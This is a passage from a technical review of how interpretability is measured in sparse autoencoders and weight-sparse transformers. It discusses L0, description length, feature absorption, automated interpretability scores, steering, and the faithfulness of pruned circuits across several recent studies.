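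Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The SAEs with the most active features learned small dots and fragments, while those with the fewest learned something close to whole digits from the training data. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could occur in several digits. Strokes do seem the most natural parts of a digit, but the researchers relied on their own judgment of a few pictures and didn't test whether people could do more with the strokes than with the fragments.

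### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one feature often turns into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. This can be useful if the narrower features mark a real distinction, but it can also produce dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse the simplest case, with two concepts that are each either present or absent. An SAE can learn one feature for each concept and activate both when both concepts are present, or it can learn three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both", of which at most one is active at a time. Both sets of features reconstruct the activations equally well. The three-feature set always has a lower average L0, because an input with both concepts activates one feature instead of two.

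The number of bits can go either way. On average, it takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to report whether a feature is active, if it is active with probability p. Suppose each concept is present in 10 percent of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together in 1 percent of inputs. The table compares this with a case in which they occur together in 9 percent.

| | Together in 1% | Together in 9% |
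|---|---|---|
| L0, two features | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0, three features | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Bits, two features | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits, three features | 0.954 | 0.598 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, but it shortens the description only when the concepts usually occur together. The break-even point is at about 2.5 percent of inputs. Intuitively, a feature for French cooking adds little if there are already features for "French" and "cooking", but "San" and "Francisco" appear together so often that a single feature for the pair is worth having.

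The independent case takes extra bits because the formula counts the bits for each feature separately. No two of "only A", "only B" and "both" can be active together, so reporting all three repeats some information. The difference is small, at less than 2 percent of the total. An SAE's designer would also need to choose how precisely to record each strength, and a slightly different precision could easily affect a comparison of two real SAEs more than this difference does.

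### Independent additivity and feature absorption

A short description can still be unreadable. Nobody can read part of a compressed computer file, for example, without decoding the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader would have to learn how features interact, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 312 million pairs.

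They argue that any SAE with the decoder described above meets this requirement, because each feature adds its own vector whatever else is active. That is true of the vectors, but a person may still be unable to understand one feature without knowing about another. The clearest example is feature absorption, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) illustrates with a general feature for maths and a specific one for algebra. A text about algebra should activate both. But if the algebra feature's direction also includes the maths direction, the SAE can leave the maths feature off and still rebuild the activations. L0 falls by one, so training for sparsity encourages this. The "maths" feature now means maths other than algebra, and a researcher who uses it to find every text about maths will miss some without warning.

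Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a similar case with animals and birds, although they don't call it absorption. Suppose 10 percent of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds.

| Features and how to report them | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird" | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| "Bird" and "animal", each reported separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.15 | 0.569 |

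L0 is lower for the dictionary in which "bird" has absorbed part of "animal". Description length is slightly shorter for the dictionary with a complete "animal" feature, but only if the SAE has a hierarchy, which lets the sender skip "bird" when there is no animal. In an ordinary SAE without a hierarchy, the complete "animal" feature takes about a third more bits than the absorbed version. Replacing L0 with description length therefore doesn't solve the absorption problem unless researchers also redesign the SAE.

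### Automated interpretability scores

An SAE can have too many features for people to examine, so researchers usually use a language model instead. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The SAE's automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over a sample of features. In a variant called fuzzing, the model judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

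Researchers use "sparsity" in opposite ways, which makes it easy to misread how these scores vary with L0. A sparser SAE normally has fewer active features, but when Tian and colleagues write that a result improves as sparsity increases, they mean with more active features. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) uses "higher sparsity" in its abstract for more active features, but later calls the same SAEs "less-sparse". In *CE-Bench* (2025), Gulko, Peng and Kumar subtract "sparsity" from their interpretability score without defining the term. They apparently mean the number of active features, since subtracting the share of inactive features would penalise the SAEs they expect to be better.

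SAEs with a low L0, meaning few active features per token, mostly get better automated scores. Balagansky and colleagues compared SAEs with 32 and 128 active features per token on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. For both TopK and BatchTopK, the SAE with 128 scored lower. But they also trained an SAE to rebuild the activations as well as possible from its strongest feature, from its strongest two, and so on up to 128. Its score was almost the same at 128 as at 32. A higher L0 therefore doesn't have to make features harder for a language model to describe, and the effect depends partly on the training method.

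Gulko and colleagues provide indirect evidence for the same trend. Their benchmark measures how differently features respond to pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject, without using a language-model judge. Across 48 SAEs, its rank correlation with standard automated scores was 0.55. Subtracting a quarter of the sparsity term raised this to 0.71, so the number of active features seems to help predict the standard score. But they chose the fraction that gave the best match on these same SAEs, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

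They also report that wider SAEs are more interpretable, based on SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. But the widest SAEs also had the fewest active features, and the score subtracts a penalty for active features, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of width.

Tian and colleagues found that features in SAEs with larger dictionaries are less sensitive on average, which ordinary scores may not show. A feature's sensitivity is how reliably it activates on new passages similar to those that already activate it. To measure this, a language model read 15 passages that activated a feature and wrote ten similar ones, and the researchers counted how many of the new passages activated it. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. At a given dictionary size, SAEs with a larger number of active features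 had higher average sensitivity.

A low sensitivity could mean that the language model wrote bad imitations. To check, the researchers had people rate passages without knowing where they came from. People judged 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave 83 percent of the real examples the same rating, so most of the failures seem to come from the features rather than the passages. Among 1,347 features with automated scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages. Such a feature can look clear to someone who reads only the passages that activate it.

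Absorption would explain both trends if it is common, since wide dictionaries have more specific features to absorb the general ones, and a tight limit on active features makes absorption more useful. Tian and colleagues didn't test whether absorption was the cause. The exact size of the decline is also uncertain because they had to drop features that were rare or needed a long context, which removed 51 percent of features from the narrower dictionaries and 79 percent from the widest.

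### Do language models judge features as people do?

A language model might find patterns in a feature's passages that people can't see, or miss ones that they can. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared language models with people on a task that needs no written description of the feature. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

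People were right 65 percent of the time on average across 56 features from SAEs with 32 active features per token. The features that were easy for people were largely the same ones that were easy for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (rank correlation 0.85). People usually scored higher than the model, which suggests that it was not relying on patterns too obscure for a human reader.

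This is encouraging for automated evaluation, but the human participants were the researchers themselves, who knew how SAEs work and what the study was for. Each feature also got only 10 to 20 human trials on average. Most automated scores depend on a written description, which this task was designed to avoid. Paulo and Belrose write that earlier methods agreed less well with people, although the people in those studies were not doing exactly the same task as the model.

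The features were easier to recognise when they were strongly active. People's accuracy rose to 78 percent on passages from the top of a feature's activation range. L0 counts a barely active feature the same as a very active one, so two tokens could each have 32 active features even though one token's features are much easier to recognise than the other's.

Recognising one feature at a time is also much easier than using a whole set of them to predict what a network will do. Paulo and Belrose mention a more demanding test from their earlier work, in which each feature's strength is predicted from the text and the predictions replace the real values in the network. If the descriptions of the features were good enough, the network would still work. They tried this with a language model making the predictions, and the results were mostly negative. None of the studies in this section asked people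 to predict a network's output from its active features, so there seems to be no direct evidence that a lower L0 makes a network easier to simulate.

### Random networks and random features

Even a feature that everyone can recognise may reveal nothing about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. The random copies can't do anything useful with language, but in many settings, particularly with the larger models, their features got automated interpretability scores similar to those of the trained models' features.

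This is probably because a random network still treats the same word in roughly the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that activates on one word, and a language model can describe that feature accurately. As a check, the researchers gave a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word was represented differently each time. Scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

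Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, whereas features in the random copies mostly responded to one token or a few. The automated score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only how well a description fits. It may even be higher for the less interesting features, since "the word 'serendipitous'" is an easier description to apply than "an unexpected change of plan".

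Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and made part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, and in a third, they let the directions change but kept them close to their random starting points. The best results for these SAEs were close to those of fully trained ones:

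| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These SAEs were only partly random. In the first version, the encoder could still learn which passages activated each feature, so it isn't surprising that a language model could describe some of the features. In the third, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which left plenty of room to learn. The results are still a serious problem for the tests. Researchers had taken high scores as a sign that an SAE had found the network's own concepts, and if that were right, an SAE limited to directions near random ones should have scored much worse.

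### Comparison with human concept labels

Features are less likely to score well by accident when the score compares them with concepts chosen by people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used two sets of images that people had already labelled, one with the colours, shapes and patterns of birds and the other with everyday objects. They trained SAEs on two image-recognition networks. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the labelled images and inactive on the rest. They allowed more than one feature because splitting can spread a concept over several.

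A feature might match a label only because it responds to something that often appears with what the label describes. One feature that matched "sports ball", for example, responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in a single respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. If the matched features represent spots, they should switch on when the spots appear. For an SAE with random weights, the score on this test dropped to nearly zero, while several existing measures hardly changed or even rose. This check used a random SAE on a trained network, so it doesn't show whether the test would also detect a random network like those of Heap and colleagues.

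With a dictionary of 1,024 features, TopK SAEs matched the bird labels best at an L0 of 16 or 32 active features, within a tested range of 8 to 128. For everyday objects, matches were about equally good up to 32 and then got worse. Larger dictionaries often matched more labels but responded less reliably to the edited pictures, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. However, some designs kept improving up to 2,048 or 4,096 features, and the decline was milder on one of the two networks. All these dictionaries are much smaller than those used for language models.

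The best L0 may also depend on the labels. The bird images average about 32 labelled attributes each, so an SAE with about that many active features has an advantage. Someone who labelled only the species might find that a much lower L0 works best.

These results come from human labels, not from people using the features. The test measures agreement with a particular vocabulary, which is related to interpretability but narrower. A feature gets no credit for a clear concept that nobody labelled. In one case, the features that matched "orange upperparts" picked out birds that were orange underneath. This counted as an error, although a person would probably easily understand "orange bird".

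### Steering with interpretable features

Researchers also use SAE features to steer a language model by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Strengthening a "cake" feature, for example, should make the model produce text about cake. If a high automated score means a feature's description is right, we might expect SAEs with high scores to be better for steering.

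Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and average L0 values from about 50 to 820. Another language model scored the steered text on how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Kendall's τ between the automated interpretability score and this steering score was 0.298. Of two SAEs picked at random, the one with the higher automated score would therefore be better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

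The relationship was strongest among SAEs with few active features:

| Active features per token | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.074 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.382 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 0.367 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 0.284 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.848 |

Each row includes only 15 SAEs, so the individual values are uncertain, and only the top one is statistically significant. Each row also mixes SAEs from all three language models, so differences between those models could explain part of the correlation. Automated scores seem to be a weak guide to steering overall, and perhaps a better one when L0 is low.

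Choosing the right features made a bigger difference. Wang and colleagues selected the features that, when strengthened, most changed the model's confidence about its next token, regardless of whether anyone could describe those features. This raised the average steering score, which has a maximum of 2, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the language model.

After this selection, the researchers compared interpretability with the percentage by which selection had improved the steering score, rather than with the score itself. The correlation fell to about zero (−0.07), and they suggest that interpretability may even be a disadvantage among the features that steer best. But an SAE that steers badly at first can double its score more easily than one that already steers well, so the result gives little reason to think that the best features for steering are harder to understand.

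## Circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

A list of active features shows what a network represents on one input, but not how it gets from there to its answer, so researchers look for circuits. In an ordinary language model, a neuron can have thousands of connections, and even a simple behaviour may involve more of them than a person could check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with almost all connections removed, and used the number of edges in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability. Their circuits were much smaller than those of ordinary models, and the researchers used one to predict mistakes the model would make. But a later replication showed that the same extraction method can produce small, readable circuits that misdescribe the model.

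### Training with one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers, the kind of network used in most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token and updates it layer by layer. Each entry in the list is called a channel. Some layers consist of neurons, which read a few channels and write to others at the same token. Other layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

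Gao and colleagues trained their transformers to continue Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, reaching about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels. They limited activations much less strictly, setting about three-quarters of them to zero.

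Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary (dense) models of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### From 20 Python tasks to a number of edges

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string, because the code continues with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

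For each task, they pruned the model by removing as many nodes as they could while keeping the task error at a target level. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

To decide which nodes to remove, they gave every node an on-off switch and used training to find the settings that minimise

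loss on the task + c × number of nodes left on,

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right continuation.

Pruning minimises nodes, but the size that Gao and colleagues report is the geometric mean of the number of edges in the 20 circuits:

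size = (e₁ × e₂ × … × e₂₀)^(1/20).

Circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, while their ordinary average is 370. The geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result, but it also understates how hard that circuit would be to read.

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges. Some of this difference may come from the counting method. Pruning removes nodes but not individual edges, and in a dense model almost every weight between two remaining nodes is nonzero. Ten neurons that each take input from the same ten channels have 100 edges, even if 90 of the weights are too small to matter. In a sparse model, training sets most such weights to zero.

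When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero in a model of fixed size, the circuits for particular tasks shrank, but the model got worse at predicting code. When they enlarged the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits shrank and the model got better at predicting code. But enlarging the model this way increases its total description length, because it takes log₂ N bits to say which of N weights is nonzero. A model with four times as many weights in total needs two more bits for each nonzero one.

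Gao and colleagues also tested how well each circuit worked when every node could take only two values, because a node that is either on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. The results were noisy, but at a fixed model size, circuits from models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, even though they had more edges and so were less simple by that measure. The researchers add that some nodes seem understandable without being on-off, such as one in the bracket-counting task that has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

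### How the model closes a string

In the quotation-mark task, the model sees code such as `print("hello` and has to choose between `")` and `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its main step takes place in an attention head. The head computes a query q at the current token, and a key k and a value v at every token so far. Its output is a weighted average of the values, in which token i has the weight

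e^(q × kᵢ) / (e^(q × k₁) + e^(q × k₂) + … + e^(q × kₙ)).

Tokens whose keys match the query therefore count most. The whole circuit works like this:

1. Two neurons in an early layer react to the opening token, which is `("` or `('`. Through them, the layer sets two channels. A "detector" channel is positive for either token, while a "type" channel is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one.
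2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so most of the weight goes to the opening mark.
4. The head outputs a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one, and this raises the probability of the matching closing token.

As an invented example, suppose q × k is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at the ten other tokens, and the type channel is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets a weight of 403/413, or about 0.98, so the head outputs about 0.98 for a double mark and −0.98 for a single mark.

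Someone who has followed these steps can simulate the model on this task and answer simple counterfactual questions about it. For example, changing the opening mark should reverse the model's answer, but changing a word inside the string should not.

Gao and colleagues also tested part of the description on ordinary code by holding the query constant throughout the training data. The resulting increase in the model's loss was about 18 percent of the increase from removing the query. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation outside the task.

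They also used a similar circuit to change the behaviour of a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, and "bridges" that translate activations between the two models. When they switched the sparse model's type channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

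### Predicting mistakes on long lists

The bracket-counting task is to end a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a few detector channels.
2. An attention head with a query close to zero gives every token the same weight. Its output is therefore the average of the detector over all the tokens so far, which serves as a measure of how deeply nested the list is.
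3. A second head works as a cut-off. It promotes the double bracket only if the average is high enough.

An average is a poor substitute for a count, because it also depends on the length of the text. The table shows an example with an invented cut-off of 0.15 and a detector that is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
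|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Comment with a stray bracket, then a flat list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would make both kinds of mistake, and then showed that it did. They confirmed the mistake on long lists in the full, unpruned model. This is the paper's best evidence that a small circuit can help people understand a model, because the researchers used the circuit to predict what the model would do with new kinds of input.

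Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. Someone who had never seen the circuit might therefore have guessed that long lists would be a problem. The sparse model's failures also closely followed the strength of the channel that holds the average. This is stronger evidence that the circuit helps people predict the model's behavior, because a person couldn't have predicted that pattern without it.

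### The work behind a small circuit

The simplified bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but that count depends partly on a judgment about which parts are redundant. After pruning, Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They argue that the omitted parts are redundant because a simple linear function of other activations can largely replace them. In their two checks, this replacement harmed the model's predictions about a fifth as much as removing the part. They also warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

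Circuit size also doesn't measure what else the same parts do. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 edges, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217. The researchers are optimistic that someone could understand the quotation-mark circuit without a task in mind, but think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit.

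They interpreted one more circuit by hand, for a version of the set-or-string task in which the variable is always called `current`. An attention head first copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, another head finds the token that carries that name and copies the type from it. They call this explanation partial.

Each of the three circuits took about a researcher-day of work, and the researchers chose them because they looked simple. These three circuits are therefore weak evidence about the circuits for the other tasks, which the researchers measured but did not explain. Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability".

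### Drori's replication

To check that their circuits were real, Gao and colleagues held everything outside a circuit at its average and found that the model could still do the task. When they ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed. They accept that stricter tests exist, such as causal scrubbing, in which researchers must be able to replace a supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

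Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and wrote a new version of the pruning program. There were three tasks:

- After "when", a name and an action, choose "he" or "she".
- In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", choose "him" or "her" to match the first name.
- End a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

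Drori mostly reproduced the main result. On both pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so tiny weights in the dense model can't explain these results. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori found problems when comparing the circuits with the models they came from. One test replaced the first task with a nonsensical version in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. This was larger than the circuit for the sensible version, which had about 10 nodes, but there is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to contain any mechanism for the nonsensical task.

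Pruning can produce a circuit that behaves differently from the full model, even though all its nodes come from that model, because it can remove one of two contributions that cancel. Suppose g is 1 for male names and −1 for female names, and that one node adds 5g to the score for "is" while another subtracts 5g. In the full model these contributions cancel, so the name's gender has no effect on the score. If pruning fixes the second node at zero, the score becomes 5g, and the pruned model predicts "is" after male names.

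Pruned circuits also left out steps that seemed important. In the full model, one attention head gives most of its weight to the name when the model chooses the pronoun. In the pruned version, the same head weights every token equally, but it still works because the remaining values are strong at names and close to zero elsewhere. With the invented numbers for the quotation-mark circuit, equal weights on all eleven tokens would change that head's output from 0.98 or −0.98 to about 0.09 or −0.09. The output would be much weaker but would still have the right sign, which can be enough.

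A weak signal can be enough because a transformer repeatedly divides its activations by their overall size. Removing most of the nodes reduces that size, so the division amplifies the remaining signal. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Some nodes had a different role after pruning. One node's activation was strongly negative for female names in the pruned model, but in the full model it was positive for male names and near zero otherwise. Another tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name. A third separated questions from statements only after pruning. A reader could therefore describe each of these nodes correctly from the pruned circuit and still be wrong about the full model.

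### One task, 77 circuits

The most worrying test for predicting a model's behaviour used the task with two names. Drori pruned the model only on sentences in which one name was male and the other female. In such sentences, the model can get the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only matching the first name also works when both names have the same gender.

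| Sentence | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Leo was at the store, Mia urged … | him | him | him |
| When Leo was at the store, Peter urged … | him | her | him |

The full model was right 89 percent of the time when the two names had different genders and 81 percent when they had the same gender, so it can't rely only on choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched. These circuits passed Gao and colleagues' sufficiency test, but a reader who relied on them would predict the opposite of what the model usually does in those cases.

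The circuits also differed from one another, although only the random start and the order of the data had changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this as a general weakness of methods that use training to search for circuits. These methods usually find smaller circuits than others do, but the result can depend on chance and on the settings.

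Fixing the divisors made circuits from the larger of two models generalise better but those from the smaller one generalise worse, so it didn't solve the problem. Drori notes that the settings for each set of runs came from a single search, so an unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs.

These results are also hard to apply directly to the OpenAI circuits because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Drori chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she" would then have taken about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also had evidence beyond pruning for the circuits they read closely, such as the full model's mistakes on long lists.

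Drori stresses that the results are evidence of a problem with the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The claim that sparse models have smaller circuits would need to be tested again with a better method. More generally, if researchers measuring simplicity choose circuits only for low loss and small size, they will tend to select the ones that exploit ablation. The switch from averages to zeros shows how easily this happens.

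In response to the post, a researcher who works on a related method called parameter decomposition proposed a harder test. After someone has chosen which nodes to keep, the computer would remove random subsets of the others, or search for the subset whose removal does the most damage, instead of removing them all at once. A circuit that passes can't depend on one particular combination of removals. In the cancellation example, the search could find that leaving the second node on makes the preference for "is" disappear.

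The adversary also needs limits, because otherwise it might break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in the network. In the version the researcher's group uses, it has to choose one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor them to each input. Such a test would probably make circuits larger, because they would have to keep nodes that matter only for preventing failures under bad combinations of removals.

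### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used the full model, without tasks or pruning. They removed one weight at a time and looked for the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 possible descriptions of when the weight matters from those passages, each written as a short Python function. One successful description was that the current token is "import" or "from".

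A good description should apply where removing the weight does damage, and not where removing it is harmless. Let D be the rise in the model's loss when the weight is missing everywhere, A the rise when it is missing only where the description doesn't apply, and B the rise when it is missing only where the description does apply. The score is

the smaller of 1 − A/D and B/D.

If D is 0.0010, A is 0.0001 and B is 0.00095, the score is 0.90. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its description applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test uses ten new text samples and requires a reliably high average score.

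| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages refer to nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many weights that pass the strictest test. This is decent evidence for sparse training, and it doesn't depend on the faulty pruning method. However, few single weights in the dense models had much effect on predictions, which makes their scores noisier, so part of the gap may arise because such weights are hard to test.

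Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zeros as trivially interpretable and conclude that the great majority of these models' parameters have an explanation. About 99 percent of the weights in the OpenAI model are zero. If 15 percent of the nonzero weights pass, then 99.15 percent of all the weights count as explained, although 85 percent of the nonzero weights lack an explanation that passes.

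The results also depend on what a description may mention. One weight helps the model avoid closing a string too early. When descriptions could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when descriptions could refer to the previous eight tokens. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that the allowed descriptions can't express. Changing the language model also shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

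Even a description with a perfect score shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. In the researchers' example, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. The descriptions of these weights distinguish single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other things. They are more detailed than "detects numbers", but a reader would still have to work out how the nine weights combine.

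### Few active neurons instead of few weights

A network can also have dense weights but sparse activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained such a model on short children's stories. In the version they studied most closely, each of the five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active on any token. A language model's descriptions of these neurons were 87 percent accurate at identifying which passages would activate them, compared with 61 percent for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

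They extracted circuits for 16 prompts, each with one highly likely next word, and measured two ratios. Sufficiency is the probability of that word with only the circuit's neurons on, divided by its probability in the full model. The remainder is the word's probability with only the circuit's neurons off, divided by the same full-model probability. A good circuit has a sufficiency near 1 and a remainder near 0. For 15 of the prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough for a sufficiency of 0.95, and the median was 12.

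| Next word | Neurons | Sufficiency | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| eat | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The circuit that predicts "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the" is the simplest by size. Three neurons are enough to reproduce the prediction almost completely. But without them, the model still gives "mirror" about 90 percent of its usual probability, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to redundant pathways. Someone who read only this circuit would know one way the model reaches the word, and might wrongly expect the prediction to fail without it. The researchers removed each of the 15 circuits at the smallest size that gave a sufficiency of 0.95, and in five cases the model kept at least a third of the prediction's usual probability.

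These sizes aren't comparable with those of the OpenAI circuits. The quotation-mark circuit also has 12 nodes, but it covers every example of a task and includes the parts of the attention head. The circuits here explain one prompt each and contain only neurons, while all the attention heads keep running but aren't counted. If the heads do much of the computation, the number of neurons will understate how much a reader has to understand.

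The same model also shows how much circuit size depends on the units being counted. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. On average, it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80 percent of what a single dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron responded to a mix of patterns involving body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. A circuit that included this neuron would have few nodes, but the neuron's label would have to cover several unrelated patterns.

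### Readers outside the research teams

No study seems to have tested whether people outside the field can use any of these circuits to predict a model's output, answer counterfactual questions or find mistakes. Gao and colleagues interpreted their own circuits, as did Drori, and a language model wrote the descriptions of single weights. Anyone can browse the OpenAI model's neurons on Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* page, but browsing them doesn't test whether a person understands the model.

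The bracket circuit would suit such a study. Experimenters could show some volunteers the three steps and others only examples of the model's answers, then ask both groups which new lists the model will get wrong. They could then compare circuits with different numbers of edges to see whether edge count predicts how well people do.

It is less clear that anyone could run a similar study on complicated behaviour. In a post announcing the paper, its first author, leogao (2025), wrote that the circuits are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and researchers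 may need automated tools to make sense of them.

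## Sparse attribution graphs and the choice of units

Gao and colleagues had to train special models to get small circuits. To study an ordinary language model, researchers can instead build a sparse stand-in for parts of it and trace a circuit through that. For a single prompt, this produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which learned features affected which others on the way to the model's answer. The graph's size depends on the model, but also on how researchers trained the stand-in and which units they chose to trace.

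### From a prompt to a graph

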